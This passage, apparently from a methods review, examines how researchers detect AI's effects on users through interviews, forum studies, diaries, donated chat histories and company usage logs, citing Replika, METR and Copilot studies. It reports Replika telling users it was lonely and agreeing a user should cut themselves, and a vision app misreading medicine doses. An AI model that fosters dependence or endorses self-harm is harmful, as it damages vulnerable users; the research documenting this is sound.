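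The researchers recorded each year's views in that year, so nobody could later claim to have foreseen the outcome. An interviewer who visited only in 2022 would have concluded that painters were going to refuse AI, and one who visited only in 2024 that they had accepted it. The painters' early contempt for the pictures was also a poor guide to what the models would soon be able to do. Their fear for their livelihoods looks like a better guide, but with five accounts and no comparison group, the researchers cannot separate the effect of AI from that of a bad year in the games industry.

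Meng and colleagues interpret the painters' experience as a continuing "negotiation of identity and value". That describes the painters well, but it would fit refusal, enthusiasm or regret equally well, so it can't serve as an early warning. The report of three drawings a day for the same salary is much more useful, because wage data could disprove it.

### Replika and emotional dependence

Companion chatbots offer a better test of lead time, because researchers described a specific harm and others later tried to measure it. Replika, an app that offers a virtual friend or partner, launched in 2017. The early research was largely favourable. *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* (Ta, Griffith and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 66 users in spring 2019. To avoid leading them, it did not ask directly about social support, but one of the questions it analysed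 was what they liked about Replika, which invited positive answers. *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions* appears to draw on the same 66 people rather than a second sample.

Marita Skjuve and colleagues, who also collected their data in spring 2019, found that attached users worried about grieving if they lost access. The researchers did not identify serious harm to mental health. In January 2022, Tianling Xie and Iryna Pentina raised the concern, based on a small pilot study, that strong attachment could turn into dependence.

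In *Too human and not human enough* (2022), Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues then described that dependence in detail. To learn how Replika supported people or failed to, they searched Reddit's Replika forum in April 2021 for terms linked to mental health, such as "lonely" and "panic attack". After removing irrelevant posts, they had 582, written under 500 usernames since June 2017, and they developed their categories from these. Negative experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, and some posts contained both.

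Emotional dependence here means an excessive attachment that continues even though it causes distress. The term is borrowed from research on couples because users behaved as if Replika had needs of its own. The app told people that it was lonely and missed them. One user felt guilty about not talking to Replika enough and imagined it waiting by the phone. Another could not delete a Replika that seemed depressed because it was their best friend. When the company began requiring a subscription for features that had been free in late 2020, some users grieved for a lost partner, and a few mentioned self-harm.

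An ordinary benchmark could have found some of this. One user asked Replika whether they should cut themselves and it said yes, and a tester could have asked the same question. But no test of single replies would have revealed the guilt or the effect of a change in pricing.

The forum posts cannot show how common dependence was. The researchers searched for words associated with distress, and people who post about a chatbot are unlikely to be typical users, so the ratio of 218 to 144 is not a rate of harm. Most posts described only a single moment. People who wrote about loneliness generally said it began before they used Replika, which leaves open whether Replika made it worse. Replika also kept changing. According to Scientific American, sophisticated language models were not available when it launched.

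Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis (2021) found the opposite with another chatbot, Mitsuku. The users they followed did not become friends with it, because it was predictable and did not build up a shared history with them. A reader in 2021 could therefore have expected either outcome. Laestadius and colleagues were right about Replika partly because they studied a product built to create a bond.

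### Measuring dependence at scale

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) examined the same problem among users of ChatGPT, which is not primarily a companion. The researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined usage logs, a survey and a randomised trial.

Phang and colleagues used a language model to check more than 3 million logged conversations for 25 signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. They concentrated on spoken conversations and on people who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. About 6,000 of these people spoke mainly English. Most signs almost never appeared in most of these people's conversations, often in less than 1%, but for a small number of people they appeared in more than half. Over three months, the signs changed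 little or became less frequent for most people and became more frequent for a few.

The survey drew 4,076 responses in November 2024. Only a minority saw ChatGPT as a friend. Heavy users were slightly more likely to see it that way and to be distressed by changes in its voice or personality. Replika users had described a stronger form of this distress years before.

For the trial, the researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed 28 days of using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or anything they chose. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

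Participants ended the month less lonely on average, but they also socialised less. Those who used ChatGPT most reported more dependence and a larger fall in socialising. The correlation between total time using ChatGPT and the change in socialising was −0.22, so differences in time account for about 5% of the variation. After adjustment for time spent, voice users reported less loneliness and less dependence than text users, although the researchers had suspected that a lifelike voice would draw people in. Long use of the neutral voice, however, went with less socialising and more problematic use.

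The trial confirmed that dependence goes with heavy use, but it did not establish that one causes the other. Although it was randomised, participants decided for themselves how long to talk. Heavy use may create dependence, or people inclined to dependence may use a chatbot more. Those who socialised least at the start did go on to use it slightly more, which fits what the Replika users had said about being lonely first. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it also could not show whether people without one would have become less lonely over the month.

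The larger study showed that dependence was concentrated in a small group, which a regulator could not have learned from the forum posts. The posts showed only that dependence existed and how it felt. A regulator with only the logs would have seen a small group using a lot of affectionate language and might not have known why it mattered.

### How much warning there was

The lead time depends on which dates one accepts. *Impact of media dependence*, available by August 2024, had already used a questionnaire to measure reliance among 428 Replika users and found a moderate average of 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Of these events, OpenAI's October 2025 announcement that it would test future models for emotional reliance is the closest to a benchmark. The table gives the interval in calendar months.

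| Observation | Before the Replika questionnaire (August 2024) | Before the OpenAI and MIT paper (April 2025) | Before OpenAI's announcement (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts collected (April 2021) | 40 | 48 | 54 |
| Xie and Pentina's pilot study (January 2022) | 31 | 39 | 45 |
| Laestadius and colleagues published (December 2022) | 20 | 28 | 34 |

Twenty months is the most defensible figure for how much public warning there was of a harm documented in detail. An earlier questionnaire would shorten it, but 20 months is still a long time in this field. Laestadius and colleagues could have given another 20 months of warning if they had published as soon as they collected the posts.

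The case is weaker evidence for a general rule for two reasons. First, researchers had warned in 2019 that people might become too reliant on therapy chatbots, so a developer could have written a test for dependence without reading any forum posts. The delay was due at least as much to a lack of interest in measuring dependence as to difficulty imagining it. Second, no one has counted the similar forum studies whose warnings did not come true.

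Newer research has mostly extended the finding to other people and products. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, describes a study that interviewed 25 Replika users repeatedly and found that updates and glitches destroyed users' trust and led some to abandon the relationship. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers a survey of 1,000 chatbot users, 76% of whom showed light to moderate dependence, and a forum study of teenagers who relied too heavily on the companion service Character.AI. The 76% is hard to interpret because it depends on the questionnaire's cutoff between light dependence and none.

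Other researchers are trying to separate kinds of reliance. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* argues that frequency of use is only a partial measure, because when two people chat equally often, one may be enjoying it while the other depends on the chatbot to cope with distress. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot called Day for a month. Interviewers then revealed in stages how it worked and recorded how participants' views of who had been steering the conversation changed.

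## Diary studies and the accuracy of what users report

Diaries give participants less time to forget than interviews do, but some questions are hard to answer accurately however soon a researcher asks them.

### When people make their entries

Researchers choose among three schedules for diary entries, and often combine them. Entries at fixed times, such as every evening, cover days without AI as well as days with it, but participants have to remember everything since the last entry. Prompted entries follow a text message or notification. If the prompts come at unpredictable moments, people have very little to remember, but they may ignore a prompt when they are busy, which could be just when they are relying on AI. Event-based entries follow each use of the tool. They give the most detail about that use but leave out the times when someone considered using AI and decided against it. They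 also require much more writing from a heavy user than from a light one.

Some participants drop out whatever the diary schedule, and those who stay may behave differently because they are keeping a diary. Someone who must record every question they ask a chatbot might ask fewer, or ask more to have something to record.

### Students' diaries

In *AI Tool Use Among Osteopathic Medical Students*, Brody, Schwindt and colleagues (2026) combined prompts with fixed times by texting students at two American medical colleges every three days for 21 days in April and May 2025. In each of the seven entries, students were to report how many minutes they had studied in the past 72 hours, how many of those minutes involved AI, and what they used the AI for.

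The researchers received 77% of the possible entries, which is respectable, but the larger loss came at enrollment. Of the 1,332 students invited, 71 enrolled and 32 (2.4% of those invited) completed all seven entries.

On average, students reported using AI for 36 of 186 minutes of study, or 19%. Each entry covered three days, so 186 minutes is about an hour of study a day, which is implausibly little for medical students. Some of them may have answered for a single day. If they made the same mistake with both figures, the percentage is more reliable than the minutes.

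Third- and fourth-year students, who were in clinical training, reported using AI for 31% of their study time, compared with 16% for students in earlier years. Brody and colleagues conclude that the clinical students used AI more. But the clinical students reported slightly fewer total minutes of AI use (128 against 145), so their percentage seems to have been higher because they studied less.

The researchers also separated active use, in which the student questions the AI's answers in a back-and-forth, from passive use, such as asking for a summary and stopping there. Passive uses were more common. Students classed as active users spent about three times as long with AI, 179 minutes against 59. The difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers classified use by the purposes students reported. Generating a mnemonic counted as active, while getting a difficult concept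 explained counted as passive, even if the student questioned the explanation at length. Students who used AI more also had more chances to report at least one active purpose.

Stable differences between students accounted for about half (47%) of the variation in AI use. The rest came from the same students changing from one diary entry to the next, which a single survey would miss. Of the students who had already studied with AI, 98% believed that it was helping their learning, but the diaries cannot show whether they were right because nobody tested what the students learned.

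Dhillon, Li and Dhillon (2026), in *Paradoxes in Human-AI Interaction*, used student diaries to follow trust in AI and reliance on it. They report that students moved from broad scepticism towards knowing when AI was useful, though not steadily. A diary suits this question because it records early opinions before later experience can change how students remember them. But regularly writing about whether they trust AI may itself make students more thoughtful. Their growing confidence also isn't evidence that they trusted AI on the right tasks. Neither student study has a lead time, because no formal test matches either finding.

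### Civil servants and their time savings

The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) comes closer to checking the accuracy of diaries. The department gave 1,000 staff Microsoft's Copilot assistant from October to December 2024 and asked them to record every use during one week in November. It received 300 usable diaries describing 1,424 uses.

Volunteers received about 70% of the licences but kept 82% of the diaries, so they were about twice as likely to keep a diary as the staff the department had picked at random.

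For each use, staff recorded how long the task took and estimated how long it would have taken without Copilot. The evaluators then sensibly counted the time as lost if someone had not used Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was available. This correction reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 36 minutes, and turned a saving of an hour and a half on generating images into a loss of half an hour.

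The evaluators also watched staff do four kinds of task. Six people used Copilot and five did not, and a second analyst scored the results without knowing who had used it.

| Task | Average saving in the diaries, after correction | Observed time with Copilot | Observed time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 36 minutes | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |
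| Presentations | None | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarising | 48 minutes | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 12 minutes | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |

The diaries and the observations agree about summarising but not about data analysis, where the people using Copilot took 22% longer and made more mistakes. With eleven people spread over four tasks, a difference in skill could easily explain this result, so it casts doubt on the diaries without refuting them.

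Staff seem to have been better at recording how often they used Copilot. The diaries list just under five uses per person for the week, and Microsoft's dashboard counted just under six actions per licence holder in an average working week. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because one use can involve several actions and the diary-keepers were probably keener than average.

When the department asked about false information presented as fact, 22% of respondents said they had encountered some during the pilot and 43% said they had not. These figures measure how many people noticed an error, since someone who believed every wrong answer would be among the 43%.

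The evaluators collected the diaries first, then observed tasks for which the diaries showed especially large savings or losses. This is a good use of diaries, but anyone relying on them alone would have wrongly counted data analysis among Copilot's successes.

### Blind and low-vision users

Sighted people seldom need a chatbot to read them a medicine bottle, so their diaries are unlikely to show that it misreads the dose. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, studied 20 blind and low-vision people who do need this help. Between October and December 2024, each participant spent two weeks using an app in which OpenAI's GPT-4o described photographs and answered questions about them. The app offered a short questionnaire after each use and stored the photographs and conversations, so the researchers could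 check its answers against the photographs.

Participants gave the app average ratings of 4.13 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.76 for trust. In the group's earlier diary study, which used an older image-captioning model, satisfaction had averaged only 2.76. Participants' trust in the newer app was justified for the first description of each photograph, since 92% of those descriptions contained no errors.

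The app was much less accurate on follow-up questions. Participants asked 549 questions that the photographs could answer, and 122 (22%) got replies that were at least partly false. Of the 156 questions about reading text, 54 (35%) got such replies. Both totals include questions that the app refused or failed to answer. Without those, the error rates were 26% overall and 46% for text. Typical errors were a wrong cooking time, a wrong address or a dose of 200 mg in place of 100 mg.

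Low ratings tended to follow errors that participants could discover. One person got the wrong seat number on an aeroplane and gave the lowest score. Another asked whether a cheese had blue mould on it, and the app replied that none was visible, but a friend could see some. The ratings were honest but a poor guide to safety, because a person with no way to notice a wrong dose had no reason to mark the app down for it.

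All the participants had used such apps before, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the answers alone. Beginners might therefore ask different questions and take more risks. The number of complete entries per person also ranged from 4 to 45.

Formal tests had found part of the problem before the diary study. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an evaluation of two older reading aids that recognised every word on flat printed pages but only 13% of words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Benchmarks of newer models had concentrated on captions and found them close to human quality. That result agrees with the accurate first descriptions in the diary study but does not reveal the errors in conversation. Interviews had already turned up invented details, so the diary study's main contribution was to measure how often they occurred in ordinary use.

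*Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported high trust and satisfaction in its March 2025 abstract, based on 60 of the diary entries. The error rate appeared eleven months later, in the abstract of the full paper. Averaging scores is much faster than checking several hundred answers against photographs, so a reassuring finding can easily come out first.

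### Donated chat histories

Chatbot users can often export their old conversations and give them to researchers. Most of these conversations took place before the user had heard of the study, so neither memory nor the effort of keeping a diary can distort them.

For *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), Ammari, Chen and colleagues collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates, which contained 10,536 messages in 1,631 conversations over an academic year. Two researchers labelled 1,882 messages by hand, and GPT-4o then applied their categories to the rest. On samples of 100 messages per category, its labels agreed well with human judgements, scoring between 0.75 and 0.91 on a scale that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect.

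Ammari and colleagues found that the students learned to diagnose and recover from the chatbot's failures by rephrasing a question, supplying missing context or starting again. They call this skill repair literacy. A student filling in a diary three days later would probably write "used ChatGPT for an essay" and leave out the failed attempts. But a chat history records only the conversation, so it does not show whether the student checked the answer in a textbook, handed it in unread or understood it. The researchers also did not collect information about what the students were studying, so they could not compare disciplines.

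For *AI-Wrapped*, Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026) offered people a personal report on their year with AI, similar to Spotify's annual listening summaries, in exchange for their conversation histories. Between December 2025 and February 2026, 82 American adults contributed 48,495 conversations. The software removed personal details, participants could delete anything before the analysis, and the researchers kept only the results.

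Participants were still reluctant to share their conversations because they worried about being judged, and Fang and colleagues report that exporting a history ranged from cumbersome to impossible. The conversations that people delete, or that stop them from taking part, are probably about health, sex, loneliness and cheating. Researchers looking for early signs of harm most need to see these conversations.

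Fang and colleagues report that 73% of participants received a warning flag for relying too much on AI to manage their emotions or work. But the software reduced every participant's history to exactly three "red flags" and three "green flags", so even someone with healthy habits would have received three warnings. Over-reliance was the most common theme among the warnings, but 73% isn't the share of people who rely on AI too much. Over half the participants had flags in both the largest red group and the largest green group.

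### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

In early 2025, the research organisation METR ran an experiment that allowed a direct comparison between what users believed and what happened (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers recruited 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on their software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI could be used for each one.

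| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before starting | 24% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The measured result had a wide uncertainty range, from 2% to 39% more time, but even the low end contradicts what the developers believed. Their belief had barely changed after months of experience.

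The measured result was also based on self-reports. Developers recorded how long they had spent on each task after finishing it, and the researchers had screen recordings of much of the work. The developers' records were good enough to reveal the slowdown, but they misjudged how long the tasks would have taken without AI. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, on average, so a developer who thought AI had saved 20% must have believed the task would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes (119 ÷ 0.8). No developer had done the same task without AI, so they had nothing to correct that belief. The civil servants had to make the same sort of guess whenever they estimated how long a task would have taken without Copilot.

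Becker and colleagues tested tools from early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on large projects that the programmers knew extremely well. The slowdown they found is now a historical result. At the time, coding benchmarks, experts and users all pointed to a speed-up, so anyone who used users' reports to correct the benchmarks would have become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

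### When developers would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. METR (2026), published in February, estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, with a range from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, it estimated a 4% reduction, with a range from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both ranges include zero, so neither result establishes a speed-up on its own.

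METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours.

Suppose AI halves the time needed for 40 of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60. The true saving is 20% of the total time. If developers keep half of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 12.5%.

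METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier. Some worked on something else while an AI agent was running and could not say how long the first task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR calls the data very weak evidence about the size of any improvement.

The refusals show that developers had adapted so fully to working with AI that many would turn down money rather than go back to working without it. This does not establish that AI made them faster, because the developers in the first trial had also felt faster. But a researcher interested in dependence on AI could have learned more from the people who declined the study than from the timings of those who joined.

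METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the value question was worded. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small project. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It found published work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

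*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, a 2026 survey of workers, asked about total working hours and found a far smaller effect. Among people who had used generative AI in the previous week, working time fell by an average of 3.8%, and about half reported almost no change. The two surveys covered different workers and asked about different things, but a reader who saw only "three times as fast" would still form a very different picture of AI's effects from one who saw only "3.8%".

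### Which entries deserve trust

Researchers can rely most on diary entries that include the original material, such as the photograph and conversation in the study of blind users, because someone else can check them. Plain facts about something that has just happened, such as what the person asked, whether they used the answer and how long the task took, are the next most reliable. These reports become less accurate as the delay grows, and three days already seems too long for counting minutes.

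Ratings of trust and satisfaction are good evidence of how people feel and may help predict whether they will keep using a tool, but they provide little information about errors the users could not have noticed. A rise in trust among people who cannot check the answers is, if anything, a reason to test the answers.

Diary entries are least reliable when they depend on what would have happened without AI, as most claims about time saved or skills gained do. Asking sooner doesn't help, since the person never saw the alternative. Researchers do better to randomly assign which tasks participants do with AI and which without, and have them record both. Becker and colleagues did this with developers, whose time records showed AI's effect on their speed more accurately than their own estimates did.

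## Usage logs: who uses AI differently, and who changes

A company that runs a chatbot has a record of what people type into it, so it can study millions of users without asking them to keep diaries. That scale lets it find rare habits and date a change to the week. But companies mostly publish averages, and an average can shift because new people have joined, even if no existing user has changed their habits.

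### From conversations to statistics

An AI company studying its usage logs first draws a sample of conversations. Anthropic's March 2026 report used conversations from 5 to 12 February. A language model then labels the sample, because a million transcripts are too many for a team to read. Anthropic has Claude answer the same questions about each conversation, including whether it concerned work, coursework or personal matters, how much freedom the user gave Claude, and whether the task succeeded.

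Anthropic also has a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, which condenses conversations into topics and groups similar ones. This can reveal unexpected uses that no preset question covers.

Companies that want to study work then match each conversation to O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and the tasks they involve. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has Claude place each conversation in a hierarchy of O*NET tasks, while Microsoft and OpenAI use GPT models to choose the best fit from a list of broader work activities. This makes their figures for the same kind of work hard to compare. After matching a conversation to a task, a company can attach a wage to it, usually the average for Americans who do that task.

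Matching a conversation to an occupation's tasks reveals little about the person using the AI. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic counted tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes and writes. Work conversations matched to pharmacists' tasks used about one twentieth as many tokens as those matched to statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. Some of the people asking about pharmacists' tasks were probably not pharmacists.

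Finally, the company adds up the labels and releases only totals. This protects users, but it also makes mistakes hard to catch, because nobody reads the conversations. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups use its tool to ask their own questions, and found that a poorly worded question could lead the tool to sort conversations into misleading categories. Anthropic's staff revise a question over several weeks. The outside groups had to test theirs on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models whose users agreed to publication in return for free access. Some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude conversations.

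### Power users and the capability overhang

Power users, who use a tool far more often or intensively than the typical user, are the obvious people to watch for early signs of AI's effects. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measures how far ahead they are by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model generates to work out its answer. Among subscribers to the same plan, ChatGPT Plus, the user at the 95th percentile consumed seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. The ratio for reasoning tokens per message was almost three. If both ratios describe the same people, power users also sent a little over twice as many messages.

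OpenAI treats this difference as a measure of the capability overhang, the gap between what a model can do and what most users get it to do. It also says its own employees used, on average, 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical subscriber.

Reasoning tokens measure how much reasoning the model did, which is a doubtful guide to how much the user benefited. A model can use thousands of them on a puzzle set for fun, or on a question it gets wrong. A user who asks clearly may need fewer. In Anthropic's June data, work conversations that built an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median, and a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. Yet an explanation could easily help the user more than an unused app would, for example by stopping them from signing a bad contract.

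OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy because it does not show the most the tools could do. It also does not show what people need. A median user who wants help with letters may already be getting all the useful help the model can offer. As evidence that deeper use brings more benefit, OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But people are poor judges of time saved, as METR's first trial with programmers found. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to describe the gap as a problem that wider use would solve, because it published the figures in a document promoting its programme for governments.

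Some of the company's other figures are better evidence of an overhang. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Their employers had paid for these features, so price cannot explain why these users had not tried them. Whether the users would have gained anything from the features is still unknown.

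The sevenfold ratio is also a snapshot, so it could come from people who learned to use ChatGPT more deeply over months or from people who used it that way on their first day. Researchers studying adaptation need to distinguish between these two groups.

### How use of Claude shifted

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, had editions in January, March and June 2026. In mid-November, its dashboard listed 26 June as the last update. The January and March editions allow a comparison of conversations held on the consumer website three months apart.

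| | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the ten most common tasks | 24% | 19% |
| Personal use | 35% | 42% |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Average hourly wage for the task | $49.30 | $47.90 |
| Schooling reflected in users' messages | 12.2 years | 11.9 years |

The share of personal and simpler requests to Claude rose in the February sample, but this may not mean that people had changed what they wanted from it. Anthropic suggests other explanations: students in some countries were on holiday, a wave of new sign-ups had brought in more casual users, and programmers were moving to another product. Since August 2025, the share of computing and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% on the website and risen by 14% in the developer service, where the coding agent Claude Code runs. Someone with only the website's logs might have missed that programmers were handing more of their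 work to AI and thought they were losing interest in it.

Two kinds of automated work at least doubled their share of the developer service between November and February: sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, and monitoring or trading in financial markets. These are the most useful early signals in the March report because they concern specific work whose employment figures could be checked later. But a small share can double because a few businesses switch on a new system, and the report does not establish that anyone's job changed.

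For the June edition, Anthropic replaced week-long samples with continuous ones, which showed how much the date of a sample affects the results. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Just before the American filing deadline in April, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A researcher who sampled only that week could have mistaken a seasonal peak for a lasting rise in the use of AI for tax advice.

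The June report also compares Claude Code with ordinary chat and the agent Cowork, taken together. Claude rated how much autonomy it had in each conversation on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when producing the same kind of thing, and the rest because they produced different things. The median chat that led to a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took one prompt.

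The product seems to matter a lot, and the gap persisted between sessions that used the same model. But people choose which product to open, and those who like to delegate may prefer Claude Code. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about whether using it teaches people to delegate.

In a later study of scientific research, Anthropic examined 207,049 sessions and found that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of those on Claude and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on data analysis, but the scientists it surveyed considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results. How often scientists use AI for a task is therefore a weak guide to where AI will change science most.

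### Separating adaptation from new arrivals

A composition effect is a change in a group's average caused by people joining or leaving, without anyone changing. Suppose that 20% of existing users' requests are complex and that six months later the figure has risen to 22%. Meanwhile newcomers have joined, 40% of whose requests are complex, and they now form 30% of users. If everyone makes the same number of requests, the new average is

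0.7 × 22% + 0.3 × 40% = 27.4%

The average has risen by 7.4 percentage points, although existing users changed by only two. To divide the rise, let *a*₀ and *a*₁ be the existing users' rates before and after, *n* the newcomers' rate and *s* the newcomers' share of users. Then

adaptation = (1 − s/2)(a₁ − a₀) = 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 points

composition = s(n − (a₀ + a₁)/2) = 0.3 × (40 − 21) = 5.7 points

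Existing users made up 100% of the group at the start and 70% at the end, so the first formula weights their change by the average of the two, 85%. Using the average is a convention, but other choices make little difference here.

| Weight given to existing users' change | Adaptation | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Their share at the start (100%) | 2.0 points | 5.4 points |
| The average of the two (85%) | 1.7 points | 5.7 points |
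| Their share at the end (70%) | 1.4 points | 6.0 points |

Newcomers account for about three quarters of the rise under any of these weightings. A company that published only the two averages would give the impression that its users had become much more ambitious.

The calculation assumes that no users leave. If some do, the rates for existing users have to cover the same people at both dates, or departures will look like adaptation.

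Chatterji and colleagues divided growth in a similar way for organisations. The volume of text that ChatGPT Enterprise produced grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew about fourfold among firms that had joined by June 2025, so roughly half of the growth came from existing customers. Part of that half may still come from new users, because a firm can give accounts to more of its staff. Newer models may also write longer answers to the same question.

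### Whether experience improves results

Anthropic has the best-known evidence that people learn to use AI better. In February 2026, users who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The longer-term users may have brought easier tasks, so the researchers compared users within the same narrow task, such as valuing a particular company, and the gap shrank to about 3 points. It was about 4 points when the researchers also adjusted for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation.

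These adjustments account for differences in what people ask, but much less for differences in who is asking, and they cannot correct for the people who quit. Suppose 100 people sign up together. Half succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, for an average of 70%. If half of the less successful group quits within six months, the average among those who remain is 73.3%, even though nobody has learned anything. That 3.3-point gap is about the size of Anthropic's estimate. Anthropic acknowledges this survivorship bias, and also that early adopters may have been more skilled from the start.

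To find out whether individuals improve, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine, between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so that most of the remaining users would be beginners. They sampled about 250 people for each number of days of use, from one day up to 50 or more, then divided each person's history into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last.

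Copilot's users as a group changed a great deal in those six months. Simple look-ups fell from 62.4% of requests to 49.2%, while requests to write something rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users changed little. Their messages became 6% to 10% more complex, as measured by sentence length, and their rate of completed tasks rose by 2% at most. Changes in the whole population were about three times as large as these individual changes, and differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. People who would become heavy users already behaved differently in their first conversations. The average changed because people who joined later arrived with different habits.

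The average number of messages per conversation rose across the population but fell over time among moderately active users.

Newcomers to Copilot in 2024 brought more complex requests, while newcomers to Claude in early 2026 brought simpler ones. Newcomers therefore don't always make average use look less sophisticated.

Hicke and Tomlinson's design suits the question better because it compares people with their earlier selves, but its measure of success is weak. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each task had been completed, and the two researchers checked its labels on 300 WildChat conversations. They agreed with each other only 62% of the time, a score of 0.25 after correcting for chance. Much of the disagreement concerned conversations with no real task, such as someone typing "Hi" and getting a greeting back. The researchers therefore interpret completion as a sign of how concrete the request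 was.

Inaccurate labels can hide real improvement. If a labeller is right 80% of the time about both successes and failures, a true 5-point rise in the success rate will appear as a 3-point rise. Anthropic's estimate has a similar problem, since Claude judged the success of its own conversations. But Hicke and Tomlinson found the same stability in sentence length, which a computer can measure without labels. The finding that habits persist therefore doesn't depend on the weak labels.

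The age of the data is a bigger reservation. In 2024, nearly half of Copilot requests were still simple look-ups, and people have little to learn about asking for a fact. Today's agents can take over hours of work, so people have more to learn about what to delegate and how to check it. The study also measured averages, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

Most of Anthropic's gap of 3 to 5 points could exist without any learning, and the Copilot results make that possibility more plausible. To settle this, Anthropic would need to publish success rates for the same users over time, including those who later left.

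### When habits do change

Users seem to form habits early. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied how 7,955 WildChat users worded their requests, regardless of topic. Most people settled into a style within a few sessions, and phrases they used at the beginning recurred 5 to 50 times as often as otherwise expected. People who tried more varied wording at the start kept using the service longer, though enthusiasm might well explain both.

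Users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began experimenting again. This resembles the short period of exploration that Tyre and Orlikowski found in factories, except that a new model can restart it. If Zhu and colleagues are right, the weeks after a major release are the best time to look for adaptation, and a study done between releases may overstate how set in their ways people are.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of individual change in a workplace reorganised around AI. The study followed the company's employees over time and found that the same person's output rose as they adopted new tools, so new hires do not explain the increase. But the tools were also improving, and few employers resemble an AI company, so the result does not contradict the stable habits of people who occasionally asked Bing questions.

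A composition effect can itself be an important social change. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 1,712 people's practice habits from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to after it. Experienced people did not move towards the style of practice that the study associates with AI. That style appeared in the cohorts who learned their skill once AI was available. If this is right, AI could change how a whole profession works without changing how any of its established members work.

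### Failures that users do not report

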